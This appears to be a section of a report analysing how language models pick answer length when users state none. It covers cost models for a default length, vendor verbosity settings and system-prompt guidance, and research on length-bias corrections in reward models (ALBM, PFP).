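Users seldom state the length they want. Only three of AlpacaEval's 805 requests do, for example. Benchmark requests are not a sample of everyday use, and many applications add length instructions that their users never see. But models will still often receive requests with no stated length. One objection to the whole approach is therefore that it may not solve the problem, because someone or something must still choose a length.

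### The relocation objection

The objection has three premises:

1. Most prompts state no length.
2. The model still has to choose one, because every answer has some length.
3. That choice comes either from preference data or from a developer who picks a default.

When a prompt states no length, a possibly biased preference still determines how long the answer is. A model that learns its default length from preference data also learns the raters' length bias, and LIFT did little to change default lengths. If a developer picks the default instead, the obvious bases for the choice are user ratings and tests with AI judges, both of which can also favour longer answers.

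The premises are mostly sound, although the third leaves out the user, who could save a preference or answer a question about length. The best reply accepts that somebody has to choose, and argues that it is better to make the choice openly. An identity shows what this changes. The probability that a model gives the answer $y$ to the request $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = d\big(|y| \,\big|\, x\big) \cdot \pi\big(y \,\big|\, x, |y|\big)$$

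Here $d$ is the probability that the answer has length $|y|$, and the last factor is the probability of this answer among all answers of that length. Ordinary preference training changes both factors using the same raters' verdicts, which don't separate length from content. A developer who states the length sets the first factor directly and can then use the verdicts to train the second.

A stated default is also easier to inspect and change than a learned one. Anyone with access to the system prompt can read "150 words or less", while finding a learned default requires sampling many answers and measuring their length. Changing the stated limit takes one edit instead of a new training run, and a voice assistant and a research tool can use the same model with different limits.

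A fixed default of 150 words is too long for a yes-or-no question and too short for an essay, whereas a learned default at least varies with the request. The reply is therefore stronger if the default is a rule that takes account of the request, or if an application's requests are all much alike.

### One default for users who disagree

Suppose 60% of users want a 50-word answer to some request and 40% want a 400-word answer. The mean is 190 words, which suits neither group. The median is 50 words, which is what the majority wants but an eighth of what the others want.

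Which default is best depends on what the errors cost. Let $c_+$ be the cost to a user of each surplus word and $c_-$ the cost of each missing word. For a default of $n$ words between 50 and 400, the average cost is

$$C(n) = 0.6\,c_+\,(n-50) + 0.4\,c_-\,(400-n)$$

Each extra word adds $0.6\,c_+$ to the expected penalty and removes $0.4\,c_-$ from it. The best default is therefore 50 words if the penalty for a missing word is less than 1.5 times the penalty for a surplus one, and 400 if it is more. If it is exactly 1.5 times, every length in between does equally well.

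The table compares the three candidates under four ways of counting errors. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher in the last, which uses LIFEBench's Length Score for exact targets.

| How errors count | 50 words | 190 words | 400 words | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word off target costs 1 | 140 | 168 | 210 | 50 |
| Missing words cost 2, surplus words 1 | 280 | 252 | 210 | 400 |
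| Squared error | 49,000 | 29,400 | 73,500 | 190 |
| Length Score | 60.5 | 3.1 | 40.0 | 50 |

The mean length is the best default only under squared error, which penalises a large miss for some users more than a medium-sized miss for everyone. The Length Score gives almost no credit for either size of miss, so the best default under it is the length that the most users want, even though the score penalises responses that are too short more than ones that are too long.

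Extra words waste more of the user's time in some settings than in others. A reader can stop after the first paragraph of a 400-word answer if the main point comes first. A voice assistant speaking 150 words a minute needs nearly three minutes to give the same answer.

Preference training doesn't account for these drawbacks, as in the earlier 70/30 example. Suppose raters compare a 50-word answer with a 400-word one, each choosing the length they want, and they choose the short answer 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both equally often, the trained model writes the short answer about 98% of the time.

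A modest length bias can reverse this result. Suppose the raters who want 50 words pick the longer answer one time in five. The short answer then wins 48% of comparisons, and the trained model gives the long one 69% of the time. A developer who knew what people wanted could still set the default to 50 words.

Finding out what length people want is harder than finding out which answer they prefer. The earlier finding that listeners often thought spoken explanations were too long shows that the device matters, but not how many words would be suitable. The French Compar:IA votes show which of two answers people preferred, but both may have been longer than the voter wanted. A more direct method would be to ask people for a length before they see any answer, and to repeat the question across tasks, devices and levels of expertise.

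### Defaults set by developers

OpenAI made the default length adjustable in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a verbosity setting that can be low, medium or high. Medium is the default. Explicit instructions override the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every setting, though their length may vary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends low for terse interfaces and high for audits, teaching and handing work over.

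The setting controls the level of detail and does not set a word count. The table shows OpenAI's example answers, one per setting. The word counts are approximate and come from the published answers.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why is the sky blue?" | 90 words | 95 words | 270 words |
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 190 words | 430 words | 740 words |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 tokens | 943 tokens | 2,381 tokens |

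OpenAI says the output grows roughly linearly with the setting, based on 560, 849 and 1,288 tokens for the three poems. Those counts probably include hidden reasoning, because a 190-word poem uses far fewer than 560 tokens. The poems themselves nearly quadruple in length from low to high. For the sky question, the answer is hardly longer at medium than at low. These are single samples, but they suggest that a developer can't tell from the label how long an answer will be.

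The labels also mean different things on different models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says the low setting gives proportionally more concise responses on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. *Using GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and warns that old instructions such as "Be concise" can now make responses too brief. *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra instead tends toward detailed, formatted responses, and advises developers to specify the style and structure they need.

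A developer who kept the same prompt and setting through these upgrades would probably have seen the default length change each time. This weakens the claim that developers can inspect a stated default, because they can see the label but not the length it stands for. A word limit means the same thing from one model to the next, provided the models follow it.

OpenAI's *Deployment checklist* advises developers to control the default level of detail with the verbosity setting and to specify the required content, structure and length in the prompt. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to treat the length of the final answer as separate from the quality of the reasoning, and to set word budgets where they need them. One of its sample prompts specifies an answer under 400 words. This advice is very similar to the proposal that applications should state the limit.

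For GPT-5.6, OpenAI adds that a prompt for a short answer should specify what the answer must keep. In its sample prompt, OpenAI asks for the conclusion, the evidence for it, any material caveat and the next action, and tells the model to trim introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. This could help with failures like the handwriting reply that gave no advice. The model guides explain how to adjust the default, but not how OpenAI chose the level of detail for "medium".

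OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024. When no limit is given, the model has to balance thoroughness against efficiency, and the principle doesn't specify a length.

The developer and the user may also want different lengths. In one test from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku counts as compliant. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec in 87% of all test conversations, but Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for length. When the developer's instruction takes priority like this, a developer who wants users to be able to change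 the length should state it as a default, for example "150 words or less unless the user asks for more".

Claude 3's 2024 system prompt tied response length to the complexity of the question instead of setting a fixed limit. This lets length vary with the request, but the model has to judge what counts as complex. If length bias affects that judgement, the rule may do little to correct the bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports no known systematic evaluation of such prompts.

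### Defaults set by users

Users could instead save a preferred length, which the application would add to each of their prompts. How well this works depends on whether the length people want varies between users or between requests. In the 60/40 example, it works perfectly if 60% of users always want 50 words and the rest always want 400. It doesn't help if every user wants 50 words for 60% of requests and 400 for the rest, because no single setting suits all of one person's requests. In practice, length probably varies in both ways, so a saved preference would help most when it adjusts a default that already depends on the request.

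A clarifying question works in both cases, but every user has to answer it. If the model instead gives 50 words straight away, only the 40% who want a longer answer have to send another message. Asking about length first is therefore hard to justify for an ordinary chat answer. It makes more sense before a long report, where a wrong guess could waste a lot of computing and reading time.

Recent models may ask for clarification more often. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask where they would have made assumptions. OpenAI also warns that the model can stop to ask when the user expects it to carry on, and supplies prompts that encourage it to infer what the user wants. These prompts concern the task as a whole, but a developer who uses them also leaves more decisions about length to the model.

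### Learning how much length should count

A reward model could learn which requests call for longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length lose accuracy because they suppress its effect for every request. For example, they expect people to prefer more detail when asking for an explanation "like I'm five", but a direct answer when asking what makes garlic spicy.

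Their reward model, ALBM (Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation), calculates three numbers: a quality score $q(x,y)$, a length score $l(x,y)$ and a weight $p(x)$ that depends only on the request. The total score is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,l(x,y)$$

Suppose a short answer scores 0.5 higher on quality and a long one scores 1 higher on length. If the length score has a weight of 0.2, the short answer wins by 0.3, and if it has a weight of 0.8, the long answer wins by 0.3. ODIN also separates quality from length, but then discards the length score, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero for every request.

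Training has to separate the two scores, or the quality score would again depend on length. Bu and colleagues add a loss term that raises the length score's correlation with token count and pushes the quality score's correlation with it toward zero. Another term penalizes the two scores for relying on the same features of the answer. The weight has no labels of its own, so the model learns it from the raters' verdicts.

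They started from Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. The "balanced data" method in the table evens out the training pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Score–length correlation | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
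|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ALBM has the highest accuracy and almost no overall correlation with length. It makes fewer errors than the uncorrected model when raters chose the shorter answer, and fewer than the other corrections when they chose the longer one. But these accuracies are low. The error rates imply that raters chose the longer answer in about 60% of pairs, so always picking the longer answer would beat ODIN and come within about three points of ALBM.

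The last two columns are the paper's results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into these groups by verdict, not by kind of request. A pair counts as length-sensitive whenever the longer answer won, even if it won because the shorter one was wrong. The columns therefore don't show whether ALBM identifies the requests that call for a long answer.

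Bu and colleagues came closer to showing this in a separate test, using preference pairs from four forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each reward model's accuracy twice, first with the chosen answer lengthened and the rejected one shortened, then with the reverse. A large difference between the two accuracies means that length strongly affects the scores. ODIN's differences were small across the forums, while ALBM's more closely followed the strength of the link between length and human ratings. Four forums are too few to establish how well this generalises.

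ALBM didn't consistently beat the uncorrected model either. It scored higher on the Anthropic dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%), but lower on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%). On WebGPT, it also scored slightly lower when Bu and colleagues replaced Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B or Llama 3 8B. It did beat ODIN and balanced data in all five comparisons, so the better-supported conclusion is that adapting the effect of length loses less accuracy than removing it.

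Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here, because it counts agreement with raters' biased choices as correct. If raters chose a padded answer, a reward model that also chooses it gains accuracy. A drop in accuracy after a correction may therefore mean that the correction removed bias, but it could also have removed a preference people had good reason to hold.

When Bu and colleagues trained language models against the reward models, answers averaged 261 in length with the uncorrected reward model, 228 with ALBM and 206 with ODIN. GPT-4o then compared the ALBM and ODIN answers with those from the uncorrected reward model. ALBM won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied, while ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. All the published rates fit a test of only 50 requests of each kind, in which case ALBM's lead would be nine answers out of 100 and could easily be chance.

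The relocation objection also applies to ALBM. It learns the weight $p(x)$ from the same verdicts that contain the bias. If raters favour long answers to cooking questions for no good reason, the model learns that cooking questions call for length. The weight also depends only on the request, so two people who ask the same question get the same weight even if one wants 50 words and the other 400.

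### Writing inferred preferences into the prompt

A developer can also use preference data to write the instruction itself. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, developed a method for this, called PFP. They aimed it at training that runs over several rounds, in which a model writes new answers, gets verdicts on them and trains on the result. A small preference for one trait can grow with each round. PFP tries to prevent this in four steps:

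1. GPT-4o reads existing preference pairs and infers which features decided each verdict. It picks one of five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Conciseness is one of the options for style.
2. A classifier learns to predict these features from the request alone.
3. For a new batch of requests, a program adjusts the predictions so that the overall mix of features matches the mix in the original data.
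4. GPT-4o turns each request's features into a system prompt, and the model answers and trains with that prompt in place.

Suppose conciseness was the deciding style feature in 20% of the original pairs. The adjustment in step 3 then assigns it to 20% of the requests in every round, so a majority preference for detail can't gradually displace it.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a version of Mistral 7B. They first trained the model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then ran four rounds of 5,000 new requests each. They compared the method with SPA, which uses the model's own DPO score to judge answers, and Iterative DPO, which uses a separate reward model. The table gives the average answer length on AlpacaEval before and after the four rounds.

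| Method | Characters before | Characters after | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 1,409 | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 1,409 | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| PFP | 1,135 | 1,187 | 15.2% |

Answers grew by 71% with SPA and 21% with Iterative DPO, but by only 5% with PFP. Adding R-DPO's length penalty to Iterative DPO brought its answers down only to 1,613 characters. PFP prevented most of the growth even though it was not designed to control length and its prompts describe style in general terms instead of setting word limits.

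Correctly inferred preferences don't seem to explain the short answers. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, answers still averaged only 1,211 characters. The length-controlled win rate fell to 11.6%, so matching features to requests may have improved the answers, but it had little effect on their length. Some of the random prompts would have included conciseness as a feature, and stating any preferences in the prompt may also have made the model less likely to use length as a general way to raise its score. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

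The inferred preference is easier to inspect in PFP than in ALBM, because a developer can read and edit a system prompt but would struggle to interpret a weight inside a reward model. PFP still infers preferences from existing verdicts, which in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. If GPT-4 favoured detail too often, PFP would preserve that tendency, since it is designed to keep the original mix of preferences.

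Keeping the mix can also serve users worse than a single default. In the 60/40 example, the model would write 50 words in 60% of answers and 400 in the rest. The classifier's only input is the request, so it can't tell apart users who ask the same thing but want different lengths. Only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of them would get the length they wanted, compared with 60% if the model always wrote 50 words.
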